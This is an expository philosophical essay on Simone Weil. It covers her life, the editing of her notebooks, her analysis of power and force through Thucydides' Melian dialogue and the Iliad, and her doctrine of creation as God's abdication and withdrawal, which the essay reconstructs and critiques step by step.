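# Simone Weil on Creation as God's Abdication, Decreation, and the Refusal to Command

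## Who Simone Weil was and where the doctrine is written down

Simone Weil (1909–1943) was a French philosopher who held that God created the world by abdication. In her account, God was all there was, and he gave up command so that something other than himself could exist. The world he left to itself runs by necessity, an impersonal network of causes and limits that is indifferent to good and evil. Human beings can answer with a renunciation of their own, which Weil called decreation, by consenting to give up the separate "I" that each of them puts at the centre of the world.

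Weil developed the idea between 1941 and 1943, largely in private notebooks, and never set it out as a system, so anyone who wants to judge it has to rely unusually heavily on her editors. Knowing something about her life also helps, because several of her terms come from it.

### Her life

Weil grew up in Paris in a secular Jewish family, the daughter of a doctor and the younger sister of André Weil, who became a distinguished mathematician. At school she studied philosophy under Émile Chartier, who wrote under the name Alain and taught his pupils Plato, Descartes, Spinoza and Kant. She entered the École Normale Supérieure in 1928, the only woman in her class, and from 1931 taught philosophy in state secondary schools. She was then an agnostic, like Alain. She spent her spare time on the labour movement, teaching workers, writing for union journals and marching with the unemployed.

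In June 1934 she applied for a year's leave from teaching, and that December she started work as a drill-press operator at Alsthom, an electrical works. By the following August she had worked for about 24 weeks in three factories, the last of them Renault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* (2018), she found humiliation there more than physical pain, and was surprised that it made people docile when she had expected revolt. She told a friend in a letter that the factory had changed her whole view of things (quoted in Colell Aparicio's study of the notebooks, *Los cuadernos de Simone Weil*, 2019).

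Resting in Portugal that summer, she watched a procession in a fishing village and became convinced that Christianity was the religion of slaves, and that she was one of them. A year later she joined an anarchist column in the Spanish Civil War, although she approved of France's decision to stay out of it. She was short-sighted and clumsy, stepped into a pot of boiling oil, and had to leave the front. In 1937, in a chapel at Assisi, she felt compelled to kneel for the first time in her life. At Easter 1938 she followed the services at the abbey of Solesmes despite violent headaches. There a young Englishman introduced her to George Herbert's poem "Love". She later wrote that during one of her recitations of it, "Christ himself came down and took possession of me."

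Weil never accepted baptism. One of the main obstacles was the Church's claim that the Old and New Testaments tell of the same God. She fiercely disliked the God of the Hebrew Bible, whom she took for a god of worldly power. This dislike is relevant to her doctrine because she defined her own God by his refusal of such power.

The German advance drove Weil and her family from Paris in June 1940. They stayed in Marseille until May 1942, waiting to leave. Vichy's laws against Jews barred her from teaching, so she worked on farms and in the grape harvest. In Marseille she argued about baptism with a Dominican priest, Joseph-Marie Perrin. After a few months in New York, she reached London at the end of 1942 to work for the Free French, and wrote some 800 printed pages in about four months. In April 1943 a friend found her unconscious on the floor of her room. She had tuberculosis, and she would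 not eat more than she believed people in occupied France were getting. She died on 24 August, aged 34. The coroner called her death suicide, but her biographers give a more complicated account.

### The texts and how far to trust them

Weil published essays in small journals but no book. Many readers first meet the doctrine in *Gravity and Grace*, which Gustave Thibon compiled from notebooks she handed him at a railway station. Thibon was a Catholic writer and farmer who had taken her in as a farm hand in 1941. In his introduction to *Gravity and Grace* (1952; French edition 1947), he wrote that they parted at the beginning of 1942. The Marseille notebooks continue into April, so they probably parted later that spring.

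Thibon had some licence to edit the notebooks, since Weil wrote to him from Oran that they were his if he heard nothing from her for three or four years. She hoped he would work the ideas into a book of his own, altered to bear his own likeness. He instead printed the notes under her name, but he chose the extracts and, after hesitating over whether to keep the order of composition, arranged them by subject under headings such as "Decreation" and "Necessity and Obedience". He also chose the title. Colell Aparicio points out that the pairing of gravity with grace does not occur as such in the notebooks. Thibon occasionally softens a remark. Where Weil advises praying with the thought that God does not exist, his footnote explains that God does not exist in the way created things do.

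Florence de Lussy, an editor of the critical edition, objected that the book has no chronology, though Weil's thinking grew by successive additions, and that it hides the context of each aphorism. The chapter on decreation shows the problem. It moves from a definition to God's love for creatures, then to necessity, then to Catholic communion, and it reads like an argument. Readers can't tell whether Weil wrote those paragraphs in one evening or over a year, or whether she meant any of them as a reason for the next, so no argument should rest on the order of the sentences, even though she wrote them.

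Fuller sources exist for everything in it.

| Text | When Weil wrote it | First published in French | English title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war notebook | Mostly 1934–35 | 1951–56, with the Marseille notebooks | *First and Last Notebooks* |
| Marseille notebooks | January 1941 to spring 1942 | 1947 (Thibon's selection); 1951–56 | *The Notebooks of Simone Weil* |
| Essays and letters left with Perrin or sent to him | Mostly January to May 1942 | 1950 | *Waiting for God* |
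| New York and London notebooks | 1942–43 | 1950 | *First and Last Notebooks* |

The New York notes make up about three quarters of the English volume, *First and Last Notebooks*, according to Panjvani's (2018) review. Weil wrote the last pages of the London notebook in hospital.

The first French edition of the notebooks did not keep Weil's order either. Gallimard began a critical edition of all her writings in 1988, and its sixth part gives the notebooks in sequence. The first notebook volume, *Oeuvres complètes / T. 6 Cahiers* (1994), goes up to September 1941, the second to February 1942, and the third to June 1942. A fourth, the subject of Vetö's review *Simone Weil, Œuvres complètes* (2007), covers July 1942 to July 1943. Readers can now tell roughly when Weil wrote a remark about creation, and whether she wrote it in Marseille or New York.

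The editors also corrected Weil's own dating of the first notebook, which she had marked "1933–1934", apparently from memory. They established that its first 39 pages precede her entry into the factory in December 1934, and that a later stretch follows her departure from Renault in August 1935. According to a description of the volume containing Weil's late Marseille writings (2009), some earlier editions of the essays were seriously faulty because they ran separate texts together and muddled the chronology.

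Weil put almost no dates in the notebooks, so most entries can be dated only to within a span of months. She filled two notebooks in the first eight months of 1941 and eight more in the next eight months. Collins's *Simone Weil Timeline* places most of the *Waiting for God* essays between January and April 1942, so she wrote most of the Marseille notes and the finished essays in the same burst of work.

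Colell Aparicio argues that Weil wrote the notebooks to think, not for readers, and that extracting maxims from them or forcing them into a system distorts them. Weil might have agreed. A month before her death she told her parents that what she had to pass on was a solid block, and that she could not hand it out in small pieces. Taken strictly, the objection would rule out any exposition of her thought. It seems more workable to rely on what she repeated in the essays and letters, which she wrote for other people. The core of the doctrine appears there too. In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", one of the 1942 essays, she asks readers to give up "being the center of the world in imagination" and to consent to necessity in matter and to free choice in other people. Thibon's editing therefore did not create the doctrine, though its most quoted formulas reached the public through him.

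### The doctrine she departs from

Christians ordinarily teach that God made the world from nothing, with no material to work on and no resistance to overcome. The Fourth Lateran Council declared in 1215 that he did so by his almighty power. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account became standard among Catholics, held that omnipotence means God can do anything that does not involve a contradiction, and that creatures would cease to exist if God stopped sustaining them. On this view, God loses nothing by creating and keeps all his power over what he has made. Providence follows from that power, since God can direct all things to their ends. He usually does so through ordinary causes, but he can also act without them, as in a miracle, so Christians can sensibly pray for a sick child to recover.

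Weil keeps more of this than her language suggests. Her God also creates out of love, and does so continuously. She writes that creation "is perpetual", which is close to Aquinas's view that God holds creatures in being. She drops the idea that God exercised power in creating, and with it the idea that he governs events. In her view, God and the world together are less than God alone, whereas for Aquinas God loses nothing by creating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Weil, providence lies in the universe as a whole and never in particular interventions. She counts belief in "the providential ordering of events" among the consolations a believer should do without. She wants a love of God that holds "through and across the destruction of Troy and of Carthage".

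This shocked some of the few friends to whom Thibon showed the manuscripts, because they saw a God who had made himself powerless against evil. Thibon replied that Weil had rejected only the popular picture of God as the father of a family or a king, and that providence in a higher sense survived. He was partly right, since Weil writes that things follow the natural course "unless there is supernatural intervention". This intervention is grace, which on Thibon's reading changes nothing in the forces that run the world and waits in the soul for consent. Her God therefore keeps some power, but only over people who agree to it.

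### Five terms

For Weil, necessity covers human psychology and society as fully as it covers time, space and matter. She took from Plato's *Timaeus* the contrast between the necessary and the good, in which what must happen has no tendency to be what ought to happen. Yet she saw necessity as a protection for creatures rather than as God's enemy. She called it "the screen set between God and us so that we can be", because creatures exposed directly to God would evaporate like water in the sun. In another image, two prisoners in neighbouring cells communicate by tapping on the wall that separates them.

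For Weil, gravity is necessity at work in the soul. People expand, compensate themselves for losses and pass their suffering on, with a regularity she thought "analogous" to physical law. Her evidence was informal observation, some of it of herself. When her headaches were at their worst, she longed to hit another person on exactly the same part of the forehead. She also noticed that people would stand motionless in a queue from one until eight in the morning to get an egg, but would find it very hard to do the same to save a life. She concluded that low motives have more energy than high ones.

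The one exception to gravity is grace, which Weil understands in the usual Christian sense as God's unearned help. She holds that effort cannot produce grace, because effort draws on the same energies that gravity governs. A person who tries is like a hobbled cow that pulls at the rope and falls to its knees. Grace enters only where there is a void, and she adds that grace itself creates the void. This void is the emptiness left when someone does not use all the power they have, or seeks no compensation for a loss.

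"Affliction" translates *malheur*, and "misfortune" would be too weak. It combines physical pain, or the fear of it, with mental anguish and social disgrace. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil (1909—1943)* traces the idea to her factory work, where she said she had permanently received the mark of slavery. The afflicted lose their worth in their own eyes and in other people's, and others shrink from them as an animal shrinks from death. In extreme cases affliction destroys the "I" from outside. Weil thought nothing worse could happen to anyone, because a person in that state has no "I" left to give up, whereas in decreation the person consents to losing it.

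Kenosis is Greek for emptying. Paul writes in his letter to the Philippians that Christ "emptied himself" and took the form of a slave, and theologians use kenosis for whatever Christ laid aside in becoming human. Weil wrote, "God abandoned God. God emptied himself," and applied those words to the Creation as well as the Incarnation and the Crucifixion. In her view, human beings can be emptied only of a false divinity, which they are born imagining they have. For them, taking the form of a slave means shrinking to the point they actually occupy in space and time.

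## 1929–1940: power as something no one gives up

Weil spent about ten years working out why people never give up power before she wrote that God had done so. She drew on Descartes, Marx, her factory work and the Greeks, and almost not at all on theology. Her view of how people naturally behave barely changed when she turned to Christianity.

### "I can, therefore I am"

Weil's student dissertation of 1929–30, "Science and Perception in Descartes", repeats Descartes's experiment of doubting everything that can be doubted. Descartes found that he could not doubt his own thinking, and concluded "I think, therefore I am." Weil reasoned that any particular thought might be an illusion, but that she could not doubt her power to withhold belief from it, because she was using that power as she doubted. She concluded *Je puis, donc je suis* ("I can, therefore I am"), and held that existing, thinking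 and knowing were all aspects of being able to do something.

The power is small. She can refuse to believe whatever comes into her mind, but she cannot decide what will come. She reasons that if her power had no limit, nothing would exist except herself, and she would be God. Since it has a limit, something else exists. In his chapter *La simple perception de la nature est une sorte de danse* (1989, online 2010), the philosopher Peter Winch points out that she makes thinking identical with pure activity, but such activity does not yet give her power over anything.

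To get a hold on the world, the self has to work. Someone who wants to move a stone has to find a lever and go through the steps that the stone's weight imposes, because wishing won't move it. In the dissertation, then, the world is what resists the self, and it has no will of its own. Four years later Weil asked what happens when what resists is another person.

### The race for power

Weil wrote *Réflexions sur les causes de la liberté et de l'oppression sociale* (1934) just before she went into the factories. English readers know it as the main essay in *Oppression and Liberty*, a posthumous collection. Its epigraph is Spinoza's advice not to laugh, weep or grow indignant at human affairs, but to understand them. She says earlier reformers treated the power of oppressors as a theft and met it with disapproval or arms, and that after the French Revolution they stood by while a new oppression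 replaced the one they had overthrown. Weil wanted to find the mechanism that kept producing oppression.

Weil distinguished oppression from the constraints that any society places on its members. She thought oppression begins when some people give orders and others carry them out, because this puts the second group at the disposal of the first. Marx had explained oppression by its function of driving production forward. Weil thought this no better than the old biology in which the function creates the organ. She wanted an explanation closer to Darwin's, in which individuals push in all directions, nobody designs the result, and competition between societies eliminates the arrangements that cannot survive it.

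Weil's own account starts from monopolies. Religious rites grow too complicated for anyone but priests, weapons take years of training, money passes through a few specialists, and large undertakings need someone to coordinate them. Scientists and technicians, she remarks, inherit the position of the priests. Whoever holds such a monopoly also controls the fate of the people whose work feeds him. Yet Weil thinks privilege alone would not produce oppression, because the resistance of the weak and "the feeling for justice of the strong" could easily soften inequality if nothing else intervened.

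The struggle for power intervenes. A ruler lives off his power, so he has to defend it against his rivals and against his subjects, who want to be rid of him. Each struggle makes the other worse. To hold off rivals he needs obedience and sacrifice at home, so he presses his subjects harder. That requires more means of coercion, which he gets by winning abroad, and his victories also rally his subjects behind him. Fear works in the same circular way, because the master's fear of the slave makes the slave afraid of him.

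Weil argues that a ruler is never strong enough to stop seeking power. Unlike a stone, which stays where someone puts it, defeated people can still act, so every victory over them contains the germ of a defeat, unless the victor exterminates them, and then he has nobody left to rule. The instruments of power also exist apart from the person who uses them, so someone else can take the guns or the gold. She says this would change if one man had in himself more force than many others put together, but "such is never the case". She concludes that "there is never power, but only a race for power".

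The race for power sets no limit to the effort it demands. Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter for the war against Troy, and capitalists, Weil says, accept wars in which their sons may die. Power is by definition a means to something else, but because nobody can hold it securely, the pursuit of it replaces every end it might have served. Weil wishes people did follow their private interest, as moralists complain they do, because private interest is at least limited.

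In this sense the race enslaves those who command. They may dream of moderation, but a master who practised much of it would lose to one who did not, and most masters soon cannot even conceive of it. Weil counts Marcus Aurelius among the few "almost miraculous" exceptions. The oppressed cannot stop the race either. A people that abolished its own arms and monopolies would fall at once to neighbours who had kept theirs, and revolts mostly make the masters harsher.

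Nature eventually stops any particular power. A regime depends on instruments with limited reach, on rulers who have only twenty-four hours in a day, and on the surplus its workers produce. Competition drives it past these limits. The Roman army first brought Rome slaves and wealth, then ruined it. Weil identifies this process with Nemesis, the Greek goddess who punishes excess. A regime's victims gain little from its decline, because it can be at its most oppressive then, and those who take over enter the same competition for power.

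Weil offers this as a sketch made of hypotheses, and admits that she cannot prove that power must always meet a limit. Her claim that rulers cannot hold back is about positions more than persons, so the emperor Diocletian's retirement in 305 is a fairly weak objection to it. The men he left in charge and their heirs were soon at war with each other. Rivals who bind one another by law, and keep to it for generations, are harder for her to explain. She replies in advance that collaboration is never quite free of rivalry. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow that the rivalry must always escalate.

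### What the factory added

In her 1934 essay, Weil described the oppressed as being in permanent revolt, which simmers most of the time and occasionally breaks out. She then joined the unskilled women at the bottom of the factory hierarchy and was surprised to find docility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a working day governed by orders and speed. Managers kept demanding more, and thinking slowed her down as much as tiredness did, so a worker did better not to think. "Time was an intolerable burden," she wrote in her factory journal. The term she used for the workers' condition changed from "oppression" to "humiliation," and then to "affliction."

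Weil had argued that power over people is unstable because people never stop being active. In the factory she saw that pressure can remove even their wish to resist, at least for a time. If so, a master has less to fear from his slaves than she had supposed, and the race for power depends more on his rivals.

She also learned how little the people in command notice. She wrote that "the ones who do the crushing feel nothing" and that only the person they crush feels what is happening (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A manager with a good sense of justice might therefore never act on it, because he would not notice the injustice.

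### Melos, 416 BC

Weil first read Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, at night in the spring of 1928, while preparing for the École Normale entrance examination. She reread him in 1938, just after Hitler annexed Austria, while on leave from teaching because of her headaches. *Simone Weil, sobre Tucídides. Crítica a la teología política y hermenéutica cristiana* (Bustos Cruz, 2026) traces how she used his work over the next five years. She kept returning to two sentences from one episode.

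Melos was a small island city with ties to Sparta. It had stayed neutral until the Athenians began to ravage its land. In 416 BC Athens sent a force and demanded that Melos submit. Thucydides writes the negotiation as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys do not argue that their demand is just. They propose to discuss only what is useful to both sides, which for the Melians means saving their lives by submitting. The Melians appeal to fairness, then to the hope of Spartan help, and finally to the gods, whom they trust not to abandon the innocent.

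The Melians refused to surrender. The Athenians built a wall round the city and, when it still held out, sent more troops in the winter. The hunger inside became proverbial among the Greeks. When Melos fell, the Athenians killed all the men of military age they could capture and enslaved the women and children.

The first of Weil's sentences comes near the start of the dialogue, at V.89 (book five, chapter 89). In her version, the envoys tell the Melians that, given how the human mind works, people examine what is just only when each side is under equal necessity. Where one side is strong and the other weak, the envoys say, the strong do what is possible and the weak accept it. "Equal necessity" means that neither side can impose its will, so each needs the other's agreement and has a reason to ask what would be fair. The envoys do not claim that the strong have a right to rule. Paul Woodruff,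 a scholar whom Bustos Cruz discusses, stresses that they never try to justify the threat to Melos and keep repeating that justice is irrelevant to it.

The other sentence, at V.105, answers the Melians' appeal to the gods. The Athenian envoys say that gods and men, by a necessity of nature, command wherever they have the power. They say they believe this about the gods and know it about men. They add that they did not make this law, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. They argue that Athens, in taking Melos, is behaving as gods behave, so the Melians can expect no help from heaven.

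V.105 gives the reason for V.89. If everyone commands wherever they can, only people who can't command will stop to ask what is just. Weil had reached a similar conclusion in 1934 by a different argument, in which rulers expand, whether or not they want to, because competition would destroy them if they stopped. The Athenians claim that any being expands by nature, with or without rivals, so their claim can also apply to gods, who have nothing to fear from Melos. Weil later withdrew the claim about God but kept the one about people.

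### Athens, Rome and Hitler

In the spring of 1939 a correspondent, apparently an Italian friend, suggested to Weil that brigandage had never founded anything lasting. She replied that Rome had. It had destroyed Carthage by treachery, Caesar had beaten the Germans partly by breaking his word to them, and Europeans had admired the result ever since. Hitler had just broken the Munich agreement by marching into Prague. Weil contrasted both Rome and Hitler with the Athenians of V.89, whose words she admired for their frankness, clarity and depth.

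In "Réflexions en vue d'un bilan", written at about the same time, Weil calls the Athenian attack on Melos unjust and the island unfortunate. But she valued the Athenians' honesty with themselves. They thought that the law of force applied to everybody, including Athenians, who might one day be the weaker side. The Romans, in her view, imagined that they would always be the stronger side, and they disguised conquest as law.

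In that second text she quotes V.105 before V.89, reversing Thucydides' order. Bustos Cruz takes this to mean that she already saw a mistaken idea of the gods underlying Athenian politics. She may have, but the reversal is weak evidence, because anyone quoting the two sentences together might well put the general law first.

Weil compares Hitler with Rome most fully in "Quelques réflexions sur les origines de l'hitlérisme" (1939–40), which opens the collection *Écrits historiques et politiques*. In the first of its three parts, she attacks the idea that nations have permanent characters, which would make Hitler merely the latest expression of an eternal Germany. She then compares him with Rome in foreign policy and in the internal government of the empire. The comparison centers on prestige, by which she means the impression of strength that lets a power win without fighting. Rome's rule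 was to preserve its prestige in all circumstances, whatever the sacrifice, so that nobody could think themselves able to put pressure on it. People who believe a power irresistible become as tame as domestic animals and do not rebel even under extreme pressure.

Prestige also explains why a state like Rome has to lie. In 1934 Weil had written that a "religion of power" holds every oppressive society together by letting rulers command more than they could enforce. Propaganda maintains that extra power. She now says that the Athenians recognised their cruel abuses of power as abuses, and that people who see this so clearly do not build empires.

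This last remark is odd, because Athens had an empire when it attacked Melos. Her evidence for Athenian candour is also weaker than she makes it sound, because Thucydides composed the dialogue and the clarity may be his. Ryan Balot, whom Bustos Cruz also surveys, reads the episode as an attack on Athenian self-flattery, in which Thucydides exposes the gap between the virtuous city of Pericles' speeches and what its soldiers did. On that reading, the Athenians lied to themselves much as the Romans did. Bustos Cruz remarks that Weil is hard on the Romans and always ready to read the Greeks in the best light. Her distinction between using force with and without illusions holds up better than her claim that the Romans did the first and the Athenians the second.

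### The *Iliad* as a poem of force

Weil published "The *Iliad*, or the Poem of Force" in two parts, at the end of 1940 and the beginning of 1941, under the pen name Émile Novis, an anagram of her own name. She had already used Homer in 1934, when she took his real subject to be war's hold over warriors. In her reading, none of them knows why he is sacrificing himself and his family, so Homer has the gods revive the fighting whenever the men come to their senses. The later essay keeps this idea and adds the experience of people subjected to force.

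Weil now defines force as whatever turns a person subjected to it into a thing. At its most extreme, it does this literally, by turning the person into a corpse. Achilles drags Hector's body behind his chariot while Hector's wife, who does not yet know he is dead, tells her maids to heat water for his bath. Weil finds it stranger that force can also "turn a human being into a thing while he is still alive".

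She explains this by observing that other people's presence normally checks our movements. We step aside for a passer-by differently from how we step round a signpost, and we sit and walk differently when a visitor is in the room. People lose this effect on anyone who could kill them in a moment of impatience. When the old king Priam comes to beg for Hector's body and clasps Achilles' knees, Achilles pushes him away. Weil says he does this because he moves as freely as if nobody were there, not because he is callous. Priam is in this position for a few minutes, but a slave remains in it for life. The captive women in the Greek camp can weep openly only when Patroclus, their master's friend, has died, and then each weeps for her own losses.

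Here Weil gives the observation in V.89 a psychological explanation that she lacked in 1934, when she granted that the strong have a feeling for justice and said only that the race for power overrides it. Justice needs a pause between the impulse and the act, and people usually pause because someone else resists them. A man who meets no resistance goes straight from wanting to doing, without ever deciding against justice.

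The same lack of resistance intoxicates him. He thinks he owns force, but nobody does, and in the poem it keeps changing hands. Agamemnon humiliates Achilles and later has to plead for his help. The Greeks, when they are winning, turn down the treasure the Trojans offer, and soon afterwards they are fighting to save their ships. Hector, after a day of victories, rejects advice to withdraw behind the walls, and the next day he runs from Achilles. Each mistakes a temporary advantage for a permanent one and goes further than his strength allows. Weil says the punishment follows with geometrical strictness. She writes that using force in moderation would take superhuman virtue.

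She does find moments in the poem when people are less ruled by force. Priam and Achilles, after weeping together, look at each other with admiration. Diomedes and Glaucus meet in battle, discover that their grandfathers were host and guest, and refuse to fight. Her reading leaves out much of the poem, above all the warriors' desire for glory and their pleasure in fighting. It may also give too little weight to the fact that Diomedes is obeying a custom every Greek knew. If custom could restrain him, moderation may not always need superhuman virtue. But the custom covered only guests and their descendants, so it would not have protected the Melians.

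### Where justice could come from

If the Athenians were right about human beings, it is hard to see how there could ever be justice between the strong and the weak. One answer is a contract in which everyone agrees to give up the use of force. Durand (2026), in *Power's retreat*, a review of Alexandra Féret's book on Weil, objects that such theories require people to renounce the pursuit of power voluntarily, which on Weil's view nobody can do. This doesn't quite answer Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides before he wrote his own political theory. He thought people would make the contract out of fear rather than generosity, because even the weakest can kill the strongest. But his argument assumes rough equality, the case in which V.89 already allows for justice, so it doesn't help people like the Melians, who had nothing to bargain with.

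Prudence seldom restrains conquerors, even though it gives them a reason to spare the weak. Their fortunes may turn, as Athens' did when it lost the war twelve years after Melos, and they may then need mercy themselves. In Weil's reading of Homer, the people who most need this warning are too intoxicated by power to hear it. Even a sober ruler who held back for this reason would stop holding back once he was sure he was safe.

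Weil did not conclude that justice is an illusion. In a passage that Bustos Cruz quotes, she says the greatness of Greece lay in knowing that force is absolutely sovereign over nature, including the natural part of the soul with all its thoughts and feelings, and yet is absolutely contemptible. But if force governs every natural thought and feeling, contempt for it must have some other source, and Weil had written nothing by 1940 that explains what that source is.

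## 1941–1942: creation as God's withdrawal

The Athenians at Melos claimed that both gods and men rule wherever they can. In her Marseille notebooks, Weil accepted this about men but began to deny it about gods. If even one being has power and does not use it, force does not govern everything, and people who despise force have something real to prefer to it.

Weil reached this idea by returning repeatedly to the same sentence. Fernando Rey Puente, writing in Cahiers Simone Weil's *Simone Weil, la guerre et la paix* (2020), describes this as her usual way of reading. She would pick a passage from an author she loved, think about it for years, and make it a principle of her own. She was still translating the two Melian sentences in 1942.

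### The gas and the void

In her fourth notebook, from 1941, Weil shortened the Athenian claim to a rule that every being exercises all the power it has. Next to it, Bustos Cruz reports, she wrote *rajas* and then "terrible formula".

*Rajas* is a term from Indian philosophy. In Marseille, Weil read the *Bhagavad Gita* and the Upanishads, and the writer René Daumal helped her learn enough Sanskrit to read them in the original. According to Samkhya, a classical school of Indian philosophy, nature unfolds from an original matter with three qualities. *Sattva* is light and clear, *tamas* is heavy and inert, and *rajas* is restless and makes things move and spread. This matter stays hidden until the balance among the three breaks and the world appears. By writing *rajas* beside Thucydides, Weil classed the drive to command among the properties of matter.

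Bustos Cruz draws a further connection from the word. Samkhya also posits a pure consciousness, separate from matter and without the three qualities, and he thinks this helped Weil to conceive of a God who has nothing to do with force. He grants that nobody knows whether she read any Samkhya texts, and that she never accepted a dualism of matter and spirit. She may not have needed Samkhya for this idea, because the *Gita* describes the three qualities at length and has the god Krishna say that he is beyond them. Still, a terrible formula can also be true, and one word in a notebook is weak evidence.

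In the fifth notebook, Weil quotes the Athenian claim again and denies that it applies to the Christian God, because he is supernatural, while the Jehovah of the Hebrew Bible is only "a natural God". A natural God would expand like everything else in nature. The contrast is unfair to Isaiah, who calls God one who hides himself (45:15), and generous to Christians, whose creeds call God almighty. By "the God of the Christians" she seems to mean the God she thought they should have worshipped.

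The same notebook compares the soul to a gas. When a valve opens between a full flask and an empty one, the gas soon fills both, because its randomly moving molecules have far more ways of being spread through two flasks than of being crowded into one. For the same reason, the gas does not draw back and leave a vacuum, which Weil notes would violate the law of entropy. She thought the soul, too, fills whatever space it has until something stops it, and nothing stopped Achilles when he pushed Priam away. The comparison explains domination without assuming that anyone is wicked. It also does not depend on the rivals who drove the race for power in her 1934 essay, since a gas expands whether or not there is another gas to compete with.

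Her examples of this are domestic. An angry man takes his anger out on an inferior who has to keep quiet. Weil describes this in terms of energy. The angry man saves himself an effort, which the inferior has to make for him. He has "filled an emptiness" in himself by creating one in somebody else. If he had kept his temper, the emptiness would have stayed with him, which is what Weil means by "Not to exercise all the power at one's disposal is to endure the void." Someone who can hurt another person but doesn't must go without the relief that hurting them would have brought. Weil says this is contrary to all the laws of nature and that only grace makes it possible.

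The physics fits Weil's argument here, because the law of entropy rules out only unaided contraction. A gas does contract if something outside it, such as a piston, does the work, and Weil likewise says that the energy for accepting a void "has to come from elsewhere". But physicists have repeatedly measured how gases behave, while Weil supports her claim about people with some acute remarks about anger and headaches. People often leave power unused out of habit, laziness or good manners, and it is hard to believe that every such case takes supernatural help.

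Most readers know Weil's image of the gas from *Gravity and Grace*, where her remarks on Thucydides, the gas, the God of the Christians and the void appear within a few lines of each other. In the Italian edition that Bustos Cruz cites, these remarks are scattered over some fifty pages. The contrast between a gas that spreads and a God who doesn't is therefore partly a result of Thibon's editing, though Weil wrote both halves of it.

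### From a God who does not expand to a God who withdraws

The prologue to *La gravedad y la gracia*, a Spanish edition of Thibon's selection from Weil's notes, dates those notes to between the autumn of 1941 and the spring of 1942. In those months Weil went from saying that God does not expand to saying that he created by not expanding. In a 1942 notebook, she wrote that creation consisted in God withdrawing, not extending himself.

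Estelrich Barceló, in *Creación y decreación en la filosofía de Simone Weil* (2007), places Weil's idea of creation as withdrawal between a Greek and a Christian view of the world. Aristotle's god did not make the world, which had always existed, and he moves it only because things desire him. The early Christians believed that God made the world, but they took some time to agree on what he made it from. In the second century, Justin still held that God shaped formless matter. Theophilus of Antioch objected that matter God had not made would be his equal, and the Church came to hold that God made everything from nothing.

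Weil agrees with Theophilus that nothing existed alongside God, and she takes from the Greeks the idea of a world that runs by necessity. Theophilus only had to rule out a rival to God, but Weil thinks there was also no room for a creation. If God was everything, there was no "nothing" for him to make things from, so he had to produce the emptiness himself. Estelrich Barceló says that creation for Weil is therefore "something less" in God and not "something more" outside him.

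She never wrote the argument out. Put together from the notes, it runs like this:

1. Before creation God is all there is, and all the good there is. Weil assumes this. Her belief in God's goodness rests on religious experience, and she says that to find proof of his mercy in nature a person would have to be "blind, deaf and without pity".
2. If God were present without limit, nothing else could exist. She asserts this and illustrates it, but she does not argue for it. God "could create only by hiding himself", she writes, because otherwise there would be nothing but God.
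3. Something other than God exists. For this she does have an argument. The world runs by necessity, necessity is indifferent to good and evil, and God is good, so the world is not God.
4. Therefore God is not present without limit, and has held back. This follows from 2 and 3.
5. Nothing outside God made him hold back. This follows from 1, since there was nothing outside him.
6. Therefore he held back freely and out of love. This follows only in part.

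The last step fails if God holds back by nature rather than by choice. Plotinus, the third-century Platonist, thought that everything flows from the One in roughly this way. Weil needs God to choose, because nobody abdicates by nature. She can rule out self-interest as his motive, since she holds that God's joy is already complete and that her own share in it would add nothing. But that doesn't establish that he acts from love, which she believes on other grounds.

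Weil adds to the difficulty when she writes that there must be a "deifugal" force, a word she modelled on "centrifugal", since otherwise everything would be God. If this force is something apart from God, then something outside him did make the world possible, and step 5 is false. If it is God's own act, which is the more charitable reading and probably the right one, then "deifugal force" is only another name for his withdrawal.

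Weil's claim that unlimited presence leaves no room for anything else predates her Christianity and goes back to the remark in her student dissertation about what would follow if her own power had no limit. Some ten years later she applied the same reasoning to God. Nothing outside God can limit him, so any limit has to come from him. She may have seen no need to defend the premise because she had held it for so long. She also held it well before anyone could have pointed out to her how much the result resembles a doctrine of Jewish mysticism.

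The argument also doesn't prove that God exists, since it assumes he does. At most it explains how a good God and an indifferent world could both be real. Someone who doubts God has a simpler account of why the world is indifferent, and Weil doesn't really dispute this. She calls the belief that creation is a work of mercy a "conjecture by analogy", made by people who have experienced God's mercy elsewhere.

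### Necessity as a screen

Sheppard (1982), in *The Idea of the Absence of God in Simone Weil*, argues that we cannot understand Weil's account of God's absence without understanding her account of necessity. She connects the two in a later notebook, where she writes that God "necessarily" abandoned what is other than himself by creating it. Creating the world and leaving it alone were therefore a single act, and necessity is how a world left alone works.

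Weil begins her note on the screen with a list of horrors, including crushing labour, torture, violent death and disease, and says that these "constitute divine love". Her reason is that God withdraws so that people can love him. Without shelter from him, she says, they would evaporate, and there would not be "enough 'I'" left in them to surrender for love's sake.

The screen therefore protects the creature's capacity to love God. To love, a creature has to be someone, with a place and a history of its own, and an overwhelming presence would take away both. Kant similarly worried that if God and eternity stood constantly before our eyes, people would do their duty out of fear and hope, and their actions would lose all moral worth. Weil goes further and doubts whether anybody would be left to act.

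It is much less clear why the screen has to be so harsh. Distance, delay and solid objects seem to give a person enough shelter, yet Weil adds torture to the list as though it came with them. She may think it does, because matter that obeys laws will burn a hand as readily as it boils water. In her New York notes, she had to face the question of whether that answers the complaint against God.

Weil illustrates the fairness of this arrangement with Matthew's gospel, where Jesus says that the Father makes his sun rise on the evil and the good, and sends rain on the just and the unjust. She reads this as a description of law, though Jesus offers it as a reason to love one's enemies and preachers usually take it as a sign of God's generosity. Wheat grows if it is watered and dies in a drought, whether the farmer is a thief or an honest man. Weil calls necessity an image by which the mind can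 conceive of God's impartiality, and says that God himself obeys, in the sense that he lets necessity operate freely.

A world in which fortune does not depend on merit has an advantage over one in which God rewards the good, because it is the only kind in which anyone can find out whether a person's love of God depends on reward. If the sun shone only on the just, everyone could see at once who the just were, and people would be just for the sake of the sunshine. Weil copied into her notebook Satan's question about Job, whether he loves God for God's own sake, and asked if Job's love was on the level of sheep, fields of corn and numerous children.

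But impartial laws do not produce equal results. The wind that carried fishing boats to Melos also carried the Athenian fleet, and it helped the Athenians more. When Weil says that God is impartial, she means that he has no favourites, and this does not protect the weak.

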